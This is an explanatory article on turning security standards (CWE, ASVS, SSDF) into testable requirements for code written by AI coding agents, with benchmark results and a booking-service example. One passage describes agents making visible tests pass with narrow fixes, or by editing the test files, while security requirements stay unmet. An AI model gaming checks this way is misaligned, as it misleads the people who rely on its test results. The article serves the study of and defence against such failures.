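# Security requirements, acceptance tests and evidence of compliance for AI-generated code

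## What are security requirements, acceptance tests and evidence?

A security requirement is a statement of what software must refuse, protect or limit, including when an attacker chooses its inputs. An acceptance test is one that code must pass before the people responsible for a product accept the code. Evidence of compliance is anything that lets someone who did not write the software, such as a customer or an auditor, judge whether it meets its requirements. Software engineers used all three long before AI and now apply them to the output of coding agents. These are AI systems that read a code base, write or change files, run commands and revise their work with little supervision.

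Code can do everything its owner asked for and still be open to attack. A booking site may take bookings correctly but let any customer cancel another customer's booking. Someone who tests the site by making and cancelling their own bookings won't notice this flaw. Security therefore needs its own tests and evidence.

### The logical form of a requirement

A functional requirement describes what software should do for people who use it as intended. A functional test checks a sample of that behaviour. The tester chooses a finite list of expected inputs with their correct outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), runs the program f on each input, and checks that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

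Most security requirements have another shape. Let A be the set of all inputs that an attacker can send, and B the set of forbidden results. The requirement is then:

*for every x in A, f(x) is not in B.*

One x that leads to a forbidden result refutes this statement, but harmless results prove it only if the tests cover all of A. This is rarely possible. For example, an alphabet of 64 characters gives about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ file names of 100 characters.

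Many functional requirements, like security requirements, are claims about every input of some kind. The practical difference is who picks the inputs that matter. Testing a sample of ordinary inputs is a fair guide to what ordinary users will experience, because they send similar inputs. An attacker searches for inputs that violate the requirement, and such a sample can easily miss them.

"Input" here includes who is logged in, what they did before and what they uploaded. Vague wording leaves both A and B undefined. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sentence "The system must prevent unauthorized access" with a rule that an ordinary user must not read, change or delete another user's resource without an administrator role or explicit delegated permission. Under this rule, A is every such request from an ordinary user without that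 role or permission, and B is any reply that grants it, so a tester can check the requirement.

A program that refuses every request satisfies this kind of requirement. Acceptance tests therefore have to include both functional and security tests, and the same version of the code has to pass both.

### A function that returns a file

Suppose that a function must return the file a user requests, and must never return a file from outside the folder /srv/reports. A first attempt in the language Python might look like this:

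```python
def download(path):
    if not path.startswith("/srv/reports/"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(path).read()
```

An ordinary test requests /srv/reports/march.txt, compares the result with the file's known contents, and passes. A more careful tester also requests /etc/passwd, which lists the user accounts on a Unix machine, and expects a refusal. That test passes too. Then an attacker requests /srv/reports/../../etc/passwd. The check lets this through because the path starts with /srv/reports/. The operating system goes up one folder for each "..", reaches the top of the file system, and opens /etc/passwd.

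Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, shows the same mistake in a Java program that deletes files. The program accepts any path that begins with /safe_dir/, so an attacker can use ".." to delete a file in the folder above. Depending on what a program does with the path, an attacker may read secrets, overwrite data or plant code that the machine later runs.

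The usual repair is to resolve the path with a function such as realpath, which follows ".." and symbolic links (files that point to other files), before checking that the result is inside the permitted folder. MITRE describes two ways that deleting "../" from the input instead can fail. Code that deletes only the first "../" turns ../../../etc/passwd into ../../etc/passwd, which still leads outside the folder. Code that deletes every "../" in one pass would pass a test that used only that string, but it turns .../...// into ../.

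A security test checks that an attack or a forbidden action fails. Like any other test, it needs a test oracle, the rule or program that decides whether a run passed. For march.txt, the oracle compares the result with the known text. The oracle for the attack is less obvious because a refusal, an empty reply and a crash all keep the password file secret, and somebody has to decide which of them count as a pass.

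Formal verification replaces the sample of inputs with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It is the direct way to establish a claim about every x in A. The proof covers only what the specification describes, so if its author forgot symbolic links when describing the folder rule, the proof does not cover them.

### CWE, ASVS and SSDF

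Such requirements can draw on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities in software and hardware. Each weakness type has a number, so CWE-22 means path traversal in any programming language or product. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the catalogue, and the non-profit organisation MITRE operates the institute that manages it, according to MITRE's *A Community-Developed List of Software & Hardware Weakness Types*. The catalogue turned 20 in 2026. Its release of 28 October that year contains 956 weaknesses and 1,477 entries in all, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026).

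Unlike CWE, which lists weaknesses, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) lists security requirements for web applications. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the standard and released the current version, 5.0.0, on 30 May 2025. OWASP intends it to help owners assess their applications, guide developers and provide wording for contracts. Each requirement has a number. For example, v5.0.0-1.2.5 covers protection against command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command on the machine. OWASP recommends quoting the version with the requirement number, since the numbering can change between versions.

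Some ASVS items are not claims about every input. SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0* quotes one, item 16.3.4, which requires the application to log unexpected errors and failures of its security controls. A tester can cause such a failure and look for it in the log.

ASVS has three cumulative levels, so an application at Level 2 must also meet the Level 1 requirements. According to *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, an overview by the software-architecture project arc42, Level 1 contains about 20% of the requirements and covers first defences against the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities. Level 2 adds about 50%, which address rarer or more complex attacks. Level 3 adds the rest, around 90 requirements by SoftwareMill's count, including a plan for moving to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. Many descriptions still call the levels "minimum",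 "standard" and "advanced", but version 5 dropped those labels, and the levels are now relative to risk (Yardeni, 2026, *What's new in ASVS v5*).

Two other changes in version 5 concern evidence. The old Level 1 had 131 items because the whole level was meant to be checkable by black-box testing, in which the tester sends requests from outside and never sees the code. SoftwareMill reports that the new version treats black-box testing alone as insufficient and expects the verifier to have access to internal material. Version 5 also drops the direct links from ASVS items to CWE numbers, some of which were ambiguous. A scan that finds no known weakness does not establish that the software meets a requirement. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, makes the same point about benchmarks for AI-written code, which look for common weaknesses but do not check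 which requirements apply to a program.

The *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out practices for organisations that make software. It divides them into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST defines the practices by their outcomes, does not intend them as a checklist and leaves the choice of tools open. Task PO.1.2 is to identify and document all the security requirements that the organisation's own software must meet, and to maintain them over time. A draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), suggests ways to do this, such as verifying compliance at key points in development and setting up a procedure for exceptions, with periodic reviews of approved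 exceptions. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but version 1.1 was still the latest final version when NIST updated its framework page on 13 April.

### From a standard to a record

None of these documents mentions /srv/reports, so people have to turn the general rule into a rule about this program, check it, and keep the result. The table follows the folder rule through those steps. The last column gives the usual arrangement, though organisations differ.

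| Step | In the download example | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The general description of path traversal in CWE-22 | A public body such as MITRE or OWASP |
| Requirement | "For every path a caller can send, the function returns nothing from outside /srv/reports" | The organisation's security staff and the product's owner |
| Agent | The request, the files the agent can read and the commands it may run | The developers who configure it, within limits that the vendor sets |
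| Code | The download function | The agent writes it; a developer submits it and answers for it |
| Tests | Requests with "..", with absolute paths and with symbolic links, besides the ordinary ones | Developers or testers, and often the agent itself |
| Review gate | No merge until the tests pass and a reviewer approves | The maintainers of the code base |
| Evidence record | Which tests ran on which version of the code, with what result | The team that runs the build system; auditors and buyers read it |

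A context file, often named AGENTS.md, gives coding agents standing instructions for a project, which can include the team's security requirements. A review gate is a set of checks that a change must pass before it is merged into the main version of the code. Provenance is a record of who or what produced a piece of software, from which source and by which steps. An attestation is a signed statement that somebody did something or that something is true of a piece of software, such as "these tests passed on this version". The signature shows who made the statement, but whether the statement is true depends on what the signer knew and how they came to know it.

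The rows need recorded links between them, which engineers call traceability. Grynets and colleagues link each part of the system to a threat, then to a requirement, an implementation rule, a piece of code, a test scenario and finally the evidence. They argue that without these links it is hard to tell whether a protective measure is necessary, sufficient, obsolete or merely decorative. A developer who rewrites the download function two years later can also use the links to find out why the odd-looking path check is there and which tests depend on it.

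In the process that Farinha describes, an organisation decides which requirements apply to an application, an engineer implements them, and separate steps verify that they are present. Separating these tasks helps because a person who misunderstood the folder rule while writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again while writing the tests.

### What changes when an agent writes the code

CIS and SAFECode (2026), two non-profit security organisations, advise putting AI-generated code through the same testing, review and validation as code written by people. That is a sensible minimum, but the same process can catch less when an agent wrote the code.

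Requests for software always leave some requirements unstated. Grynets and colleagues give the example of a specification that lets users create, change and cancel bookings but doesn't say whether one user may change another's. A human developer can ask, or may know how the company works. An agent can also ask, but if it proceeds without an answer, it has to choose a behaviour based on its training and the project's contents, and that behaviour stays in place until somebody notices. Farinha distinguishes two failures that look identical in a test report: a capability failure, in which the model could not write the protection, and a specification failure, in which it could have but did not infer that the task required it. Stating the requirement mainly helps with specification failures.

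Agents also write code faster than people can read it. Much of the value of code review came from experienced colleagues noticing missing checks that no document had mentioned. Reviewers with more code than they can read closely will miss more of these omissions, and teams will rely more on automatic checks, which detect only what somebody thought to specify.

The other difference comes from the way agents work. An agent runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the code and runs the tests again. This loop mostly helps with functional tests, but it can leave a security requirement unmet even though the visible tests pass. Suppose one visible test requests /srv/reports/../../etc/passwd and fails because the function returns the file. An edit that rejects any path containing "/etc/" makes the test pass, but the function still returns /srv/reports/../payroll.txt. This can happen without any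 intention to deceive, because the loop ends when the visible tests pass. An agent with permission to edit the test files can make the tests pass more directly by changing them.

The common defence is the held-out test, which the agent cannot see while it writes the code. In an experiment with a tennis-court booking service, Grynets and colleagues gave the agent the specification but withheld 221 tests and the scoring rules. Held-out tests are still a sample of A, but the agent cannot fit its code to them. They lose that advantage once the agent sees them, for example when a developer pastes the failure report into the next prompt.

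## How often is AI-written code that works also insecure?

Researchers measure this by running two sets of tests on the same code. Let F be the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes the functional tests, and S the share on which it passes the functional and the security tests. Code that passes only the security tests counts towards neither. The insecure share of the working solutions is then

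*1 − S/F.*

In the best-known result, the agent's code worked on 57.0% of tasks (F) and was both working and secure on 11.8% (S), so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. The agent failed to deliver working, secure code on 88% of tasks (1 − S), but that figure also includes tasks where the code didn't work at all.

### One feature, two sets of tests

That result comes from SusVibes, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) described in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 186 requests to add a feature to an existing open-source Python project. In every case, a human developer had written the feature with a security flaw that the project later fixed. The flaws cover 79 types of weakness. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

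The researchers started from more than 20,000 published repairs and kept Python projects in which the repair had also changed the tests. For each repair, they took the flawed version just before it and used an AI agent to delete the feature that the repair would fix. A second agent wrote the feature request from the flawed code, so that the request couldn't reveal the repair. A third agent then compared the request with the repaired feature line by line. If the repaired code did something the request didn't call for, the researchers repeated the process with a larger deletion.

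The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests that came with the repair became the security tests. The researchers kept a task only if three versions of the code gave the right pattern of results:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Must fail | Must fail |
| Original feature, with the flaw | Must pass | Must fail |
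| Repaired feature | Must pass | Must pass |

The middle row matters most because it confirms that the functional tests cannot detect the flaw and that the security tests can. The last row confirms that at least one solution passes every test. A test could still accept only that solution, so people also checked every security test and rewrote those that depended on details of the original repair.

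The average task has 66.9 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, and the security tests check for the one flaw that the human developer made. An agent that avoids this flaw and introduces another still gets credit for a secure solution.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, the programs that supply a model with tools and run its loop of editing and testing. The prompt included a general reminder to consider security, but the feature requests did not mention the flaw. Each agent had one attempt per task. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework wrote working code most often, on 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0%). Its code was both working and secure on only 22 tasks (11.8%), so 84 of the 106 working solutions were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro in the same framework had the highest share of tasks with working and secure code, 12.9%, though its code worked on only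 37.1% of the tasks.

In one of the vulnerable solutions, the agent wrote a function for Django, a widely used web framework, that compares a password with the stored, scrambled version. Some accounts have no usable password, and the function returned "no" for them immediately. That answer is correct, so the code passed the functional tests. But the repaired version does a dummy calculation first, so that every refusal takes about the same time. Without that calculation, an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist.

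Each model's working solutions come from a different set of tasks, so comparing the models' insecure shares can mislead. The researchers therefore also compared the models on the tasks that all of them had solved. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure 30.4% of the time, compared with 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Overall, Claude wrote working code far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro did so about twice as often, so skill at writing working code was a poor guide to security for these models.

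### Naming the weakness in advance

The agents might have written secure code if they had been told which weaknesses to avoid. To test this, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent two kinds of hint. In one, the agent first chose which weakness types were relevant from a list of all those in the benchmark, then wrote the code to avoid them. In the other, the researchers told it the actual type.

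| Prompt | Works (F) | Works and is secure (S) | Secure share of working code (S/F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses likely weakness types | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the type produced six more secure solutions and three fewer working ones. Letting the agent choose the types itself produced five more secure solutions and 13 fewer working ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the hints led the agent to defend against more attacks, but that its attention to security also led it to miss functional requirements or unusual cases. Some solutions that had been both correct and secure stopped working.

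The gains are small, and chance could explain part of them because the agent attempted each of the 186 tasks only once. Even when the agent was given the weakness type, about 73% of its working solutions were vulnerable, so lacking that information can't be the main cause. When the agent had to choose the types itself, it picked an average of 7.2 per task, while the true average was 1.1. Even for the solutions that turned out secure, it found only two thirds of the right types. A weakness type is also much less specific than a requirement. For example, "path traversal" doesn't specify which folder the code must stay inside.

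### Attacks on running programs, and flaws in C

BaxBench (Vero and colleagues, 2025) tests whole AI-written backends, the server side of web applications. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the benchmark combines coding scenarios with popular backend frameworks in several programming languages. The testers run functional tests on each backend and then attack it with exploits designed by security experts. A successful exploit proves that a flaw exists, whereas a code scanner's warning may be a false alarm. In the first results, exploits succeeded against about half of the working backends.

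SecureAgentBench (Chen and colleagues, 2025), since renamed SecureVibeBench, covers C and C++, where a program can write past the end of an array and corrupt its own memory, a flaw that Python mostly prevents. Like SusVibes, it turns repairs of real vulnerabilities into tasks and checks both function and security. Its tasks cover 11 weakness types, and their solutions are shorter than those in SusVibes, averaging 42.5 lines.

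### Scores in 2026

The models in the SusVibes paper date from 2025. The main source for newer models is the Agent Security League, a public ranking by Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes the method. The league uses a different version of SusVibes, with 200 tasks from 108 projects and 77 weakness types. It excludes tasks whose security tests require details that an agent could hardly guess, which leaves 179 tasks, a figure inferred from the published scores. Solutions do not count if the agent reproduced the known fix.

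Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet has a secure score of 11.8% in the paper but 7.8% in the league. The following scores all come from the league:

| Published in 2026 | Agent and model | Works (F) | Works and is secure (S) | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| 17 June | Cursor with Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 60% |
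| 4 September | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| 8 September | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| 16 November | Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

The best secure score rose by about 13 points between early June and September. It then stopped rising: Fable 5.2 was level with Fable 5.1 according to Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. (The company has published both 37.4% and 36.9% for Fable 5.1, a difference of one task.)

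The further improvement in the last column in November is probably an effect of the scoring. The secure score (S) did not change, but Endor Labs discarded 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the known repair, compared with 16 of Fable 5.1's. Discarding a solution lowers the functional score (F) as well as the secure score, and when F is lower, the same S gives a better figure in the last column.

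With 179 tasks and one attempt at each, a secure score near 35% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the order of the leading agents in this ranking could be due to chance. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, not reasoning* that the league used to count failed tests without checking which ones had failed, so one solution passed as secure although it had failed the only security test. After Endor Labs corrected the scoring and removed recalled repairs, GPT-5.4's secure score in Codex rose by 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's in Claude Code fell by 9.

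Scores depend on the framework as well as the model. Compagna (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5, take two* that Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code. Agents that are equally good at writing working code can also differ widely in security. In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both had functional scores of 84.9%, but the secure score was 11.2% for Opus 4.6 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

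*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task that only Fable 5.1 solved securely. The web server in Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, delivered an error log as an ordinary file, although the log could contain sensitive data. Before changing anything, the agent read the code for user logins and file delivery. It found that requests for such files skip the login check, and wrote a route that requires a login. The feature request gave no hint of this problem, so the agent had to work out how two distant parts of the program interact.

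Secure and insecure solutions look alike to someone who receives such code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that 156 of Fable 5.1's solutions worked and 67 of these were secure, but a reviewer has to read all 156 to find out which. Haynes estimates that this review would cost about $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the agent. The half hour is an assumption, and Endor Labs sells products meant to reduce such work, but functional tests alone would not separate the secure solutions from the insecure ones.

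### Differences between weakness types

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of flaw. The clearest figures on this come from Veracode, another seller of security products, whose *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes the test. Each of the 80 tasks is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. The model fills in the missing code, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result for one particular weakness. Veracode tests models without the tools that let an agent read a project or run code. It checks that the code compiles but doesn't run functional tests, so its pass rate is neither S nor S/F.

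In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62% across 18 models, up from 56% in the summer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%. Veracode called this a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but its summer report mentions a 72% score by GPT-5 Mini in 2025, so the top score has risen less than the average.

| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Pass rate, October 2026 |
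|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | The code uses an encryption method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | An attacker's input changes a database query | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | An attacker's text runs as a program in another user's browser | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | An attacker's text creates false entries in a log | 13% |

Each type has the same number of tasks, so these four rates should average to the overall rate of 62%, but they average about 50%. The rates by type probably include older models from earlier rounds. If so, they understate what current models can do.

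In the summer report, Veracode attributed the gap to the kind of reasoning needed to prevent each type of vulnerability. A model can write every database query in the standard safe way, regardless of where the data came from. Preventing log injection depends on whether a variable contains text from a user, which often can't be determined from a single function. Veracode concluded that more training data would not solve either log injection or cross-site scripting. That explanation was at least too strong, because three months later cross-site scripting had improved more than any other type, and Veracode described it as the easiest to fix through pattern recognition.

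The test's design probably accounts for part of the gap. The model sees only one function, so it can't look up where a variable comes from, as an agent working in a real project can. The low rates for log injection and cross-site scripting may therefore not apply to coding agents. Veracode also left out flaws that depend on knowledge of the application, such as path manipulation, where a model can't know which paths the application should allow. The high rates for SQL injection and cryptography don't show how often models meet requirements of that kind, such as the folder rule for /srv/reports.

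### Ordinary code and human programmers

None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which a human developer had already made a security mistake. Most programming work carries less risk. If a share q of ordinary tasks resembles those in SusVibes, the insecure share of working code is

*q × h + (1 − q) × e,*

where h is the rate on the hard tasks and e the rate on the rest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 5%, h is 57% and e is 1%. The overall rate is then 3.8%. Nobody has measured q or e well, so the benchmark result can't be converted into a rate for a whole company or code base.

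The same selection rules out a comparison with people. The researchers kept only tasks whose original human solutions worked but were insecure, so those solutions have a functional score of 100% and a secure score of 0%. An agent with a secure score of 11.8% did better than those solutions, but this does not show that it programs more safely than the people who wrote them. A fair test would give the same requests to developers who had never seen the projects and run the same tests on their code.

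Studies that start from ordinary product descriptions avoid this selection, but their results differ widely. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls. The prompts listed the features but left the security choices open. The researchers ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. Both agents scored 92–96% with the web framework FastAPI and 73–75% with Next.js. About half the difference came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

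In the Agent Security League, the same two pairs of agent and model had secure scores of only 10.6% and 21.8%. The two kinds of score measure different things, because the league counts a feature as insecure after a single failure, while an application that withstands 94% of 33 attacks is still open to two of them.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports a much worse figure from DryRun Security, a vendor of code-review tools. DryRun had three agents build a family allergy tracker and a racing game in 30 successive changes, and its own scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the changes (87%). This figure includes vulnerabilities of any severity and depends on the accuracy of the scanner, which DryRun sells.

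All the agents wrote code to limit how many requests a user can send, but none connected it to the application. In the game, they built a correct login check for ordinary requests but did not apply it to the live connections used for multiplayer races. A reviewer who only checked that these protections were in the code would miss both mistakes. To catch them, the reviewer would have to check where the application uses the protections, or run a test that sends too many requests or opens a live connection without logging in.

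Few studies directly compare AI-written code with human code. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming, tested more than 30 models and found between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, depending on the model. It compares this with a rate of about 0.08 for changes written only by people, from separate research at Stanford University. Taken at face value, the best model introduced three times as many vulnerabilities per line as people did, and the worst about 45 times as many. But the company notes that the methods differ. The models built new applications for a test, while the human figure comes from commits, the individual changes that developers record in a project. Much of the gap could be due to the different kinds of code and the different ways each team counted vulnerabilities, so the two rates don't show whether agents or people write safer code for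 the same task.

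## How does a security standard become requirements that can be tested?

The ASVS doesn't name the users, records or rules of any particular application, so whoever applies it has to add them. Grynets and colleagues, who work at the software company EPAM Systems, describe a conversion in eight stages, from collecting the specification to deriving tests. The core of the work comes down to five steps:

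1. Classify the application by risk and choose an ASVS level.
2. Select the items that apply and record why the others don't.
3. List the actors, the resources and the operations.
4. Derive threats and misuse cases.
5. Write each requirement with its actor, resource, operation, condition, expected refusal and means of checking.

The example here is a court-booking service like the one in the EPAM experiment.

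### Choosing the level and the items

The risk depends on what an attacker could gain or damage. A booking service holds names, playing times and perhaps payments. Its owner might choose Level 1 for a club with 50 members and Level 2 for a national chain that takes card payments.

The ASVS level limits how many items an audit has to consider. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has built AI agents that audit code against ASVS 5.0. According to Apache's *ASVS Security Audit Pipeline*, restricting an audit to Level 1 removes about 215 items before a model starts sorting them.

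Some of the remaining items won't apply, such as rules about login sessions for a service that keeps no sessions. OWASP's *監査と認証*, a Japanese translation of the ASVS chapter on assessment and certification, tells verifiers to list such items as not applicable and to give reasons for any other exclusions.

Other items do apply, but someone other than the programmer has to meet them. For Airflow, a program that runs scheduled workflows, one of Apache's policy files makes whoever deploys the program responsible for encrypting connections and limiting request rates. Another file records that people who write workflows may run any code they like. Apache's agents drop findings that match these policies and log the reason for each. This keeps irrelevant warnings out of the report, but it relies on whoever deploys Airflow to meet the requirements assigned to them. If they don't set a rate limit,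 the code audit won't report the omission.

Selecting items also takes judgement. *Incorporating Verification Standards for Security Requirements Generation from Functional Specifications* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search program trained to suggest five ASVS items for any functional requirement. For training data, GPT-4 generated ten functional requirements for each of 241 items, and the researchers kept 1,536 of the pairs. The program's suggestions were right 80.4% of the time, compared with about 85.1% for people. But the people agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the suggestions counted as errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

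The researchers used the standard because GPT-4 gave generic advice without it. When they gave GPT-4 functional requirements from three unrelated systems, it recommended encrypting the data each time. One requirement was that an electronic purse must never hold the same currency in two slots, which encryption does not enforce. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Models can also produce items that do not exist. Apache found that a model told to assign every item to some part of the code occasionally gave a plausible number that is not in version 5, such as 2.4.5. The agents now check each number against the official list, which OWASP publishes in machine-readable formats.

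### Actors, threats and misuse cases

The actors in the booking service are visitors who haven't logged in, players, managers who each run certain courts, and administrators. The resources include bookings, courts, prices and user accounts. The main operations on an existing booking are reading, changing and cancelling it. The specification should include all of this before anyone looks for threats. Grynets and colleagues warn that if the specification lacks an ownership rule, a model that derives the threats may invent a rule or miss the threat.

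A misuse case describes how somebody could use the system to cause harm. OWASP SAMM's *Requirements-driven Testing*, part of OWASP's guide to running a software-security programme, recommends two kinds of test: positive tests, which confirm that a protection works as stated, and negative tests, which try out misuse cases. One way to find misuse cases is to take each operation and ask what happens if the wrong person performs it, or if someone performs it at the wrong time, with unexpected values or many times at once. For the booking service, this produces cases such as these:

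- A player replaces the booking number in a request with the number of another player's booking.
- A player changes their own booking and adds a field that sets the price to zero.
- A manager cancels a booking at a court that somebody else runs.
- A former member with a deactivated account logs in again.
- The only administrator gives up the administrator role, and nobody can run the service any more.

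A team may decide not to defend against every threat. Yardeni divides the threats to a service that sends one-time login codes into two groups. The software has to prevent some, such as guessing a login code or using it twice. The business accepts and documents others, such as a criminal taking over the victim's phone number. A tester can then use the list of accepted threats to check whether a missing defence is deliberate or a mistake.

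Yardeni's example also shows why a requirement should state its conditions. The service was meant to allow each user five guesses. It read the count of earlier guesses, compared it with the limit and then increased the count. When 50 guesses arrived together, 47 got through, because the service checked most of them before it had counted the others. The requirement "at most five guesses" forbids this, but a tester who sends the guesses one at a time won't see the flaw. Adding "even if they arrive at the same moment" makes it clear that the tester should also send them together.

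Models can draft the list of threats. Grynets and colleagues tested this with a system that opens websites on a remote machine, so that a malicious page can't reach the user's own computer. The model received a description of the system from OWASP's library of threat models, but not the 11 threats and 6 risks that the library lists for it. It produced 12 of each, and the researchers compared them with the hidden list by hand:

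| Hidden list | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missed | Score with half credit for partly covered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 threats | 5 | 6 | 0 | (5 + 0.5 × 6) / 11 = 73% |
| 6 risks | 4 | 2 | 0 | (4 + 0.5 × 2) / 6 = 83% |

Most of the partial matches came from differences in framing. For example, the hidden list had a single threat in which an attacker takes over the part of the system that controls the rest, while the model split it into several, including tampering with the audit log and gaining extra privileges. The absence of misses is encouraging but depends on how generously the researchers counted partial matches. The library is also public, so the model may have seen the original list in training. The results support using a model for a first draft that an expert then corrects.

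### A rule about bookings

The standard's wording on access is general. Item 4.2.1 of ASVS 4.0.3, which Cornucopia's *Operation Level Access Control* reproduces, requires protection against attacks that create, read, update or delete someone else's record. OWASP's *V8*, the authorization chapter of version 5 in Japanese translation, requires documented access rules and requires limiting users to what those rules permit. The owner of each application has to decide those rules. According to CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, access control flaws are hard to prevent because use cases differ too much for any simple library or security function to fix the problem.

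Suppose the owner of the booking service sets these rules. Anyone with an account may read, change and cancel their own bookings. Managers may also read and cancel other people's bookings at the courts they run, for example when a court floods. They may not change these bookings, because a player could end up with a time they didn't choose. Administrators may read, change and cancel any booking.

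"Prevent unauthorised access" can now become a requirement with all six parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Any visitor or logged-in user |
| Resource | A booking |
| Operation | Read, change or cancel |
| Condition | The person does not own the booking, is not an administrator, and is not a manager reading or cancelling a booking at a court they run |
| Expected refusal | The same "not found" reply as for a booking number that doesn't exist; the booking stays as it was |
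| Means of checking | An automatic test for each case in the next table, including a look at the stored booking after each refusal |

The refusal is "not found" because a "forbidden" reply would confirm that the booking exists. Checking the stored booking matters because a faulty program could cancel it and then send the refusal.

The cases follow from the owner's decisions:

| Who asks | Whose booking | Read | Change | Cancel |
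|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, not logged in | Anyone's | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Player | Their own | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Player | Another person's | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Manager | Their own, at a court they run | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Manager | Their own, at another court | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Manager | Another person's, at a court they run | Allow | **Refuse** | Allow |
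| Manager | Another person's, at another court | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Administrator | Their own | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Administrator | Another person's | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Nine rows and three operations make 27 cases, of which 17 are allowed and 10 refused. The 12 cases that involve people's own bookings are all allowed. The refusal in bold is the easiest to miss, because a program that checks whether a manager runs the court, but not which operation the manager wants, gets only that case wrong.

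OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends denying access unless a rule explicitly allows it. If the club later adds a role for coaches to a program built this way, coaches can't access other people's bookings until somebody adds a rule that allows it.

Each new factor multiplies the number of cases. A booking can be upcoming, finished or cancelled, and nobody should be able to change or cancel a booking that is already finished or cancelled. Testing every case in all three states takes 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 tests. The service should allow the request in 29 of them and refuse it in the other 52. If the service also shows bookings through a search page or a calendar export, the tests for reading have to cover those routes too.

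Some misuse cases don't fit this table. For example, a player who sets the price of their own booking to zero is performing a permitted operation. That case needs its own requirement, such as one that lets a player who changes a booking set the time and the court but not the price or the owner.

Before an agent starts work, Grynets and colleagues turn each requirement into a rule for the code, such as checking the owner on every request for a booking. They put these rules where the agent will use them, for instance in the description of each type of request, rather than in a security appendix.

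### The same service with and without requirements

To test whether this preparation changes the code, Grynets and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex, running in the agent framework OpenCode, build the booking backend three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received only the functional specification. In the second, it also received a machine-readable version of the ASVS. In the third, a security model of the booking service replaced the ASVS. This model included the service's threats, security requirements, coding rules and test scenarios.

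The researchers then ran the 221 held-out tests on each backend by sending it requests from outside. They report the most frequent result of the three runs as typical:

| | Specification only | With the ASVS | With the application-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests in each run | 50, 50, 48 | 42, 43, 42 | 36, 37, 36 |
| **Typical number of failures** | **50** | **42** | **36** |
| Share of tests passed | 77.4% | 81.0% | 83.7% |
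| *Typical failures by category:* | | | |
| Business logic (43 tests) | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Administrator safety (4) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Authorization (30) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input validation (38) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Conformance to the interface description (34) | 13 | 13 | 14 |
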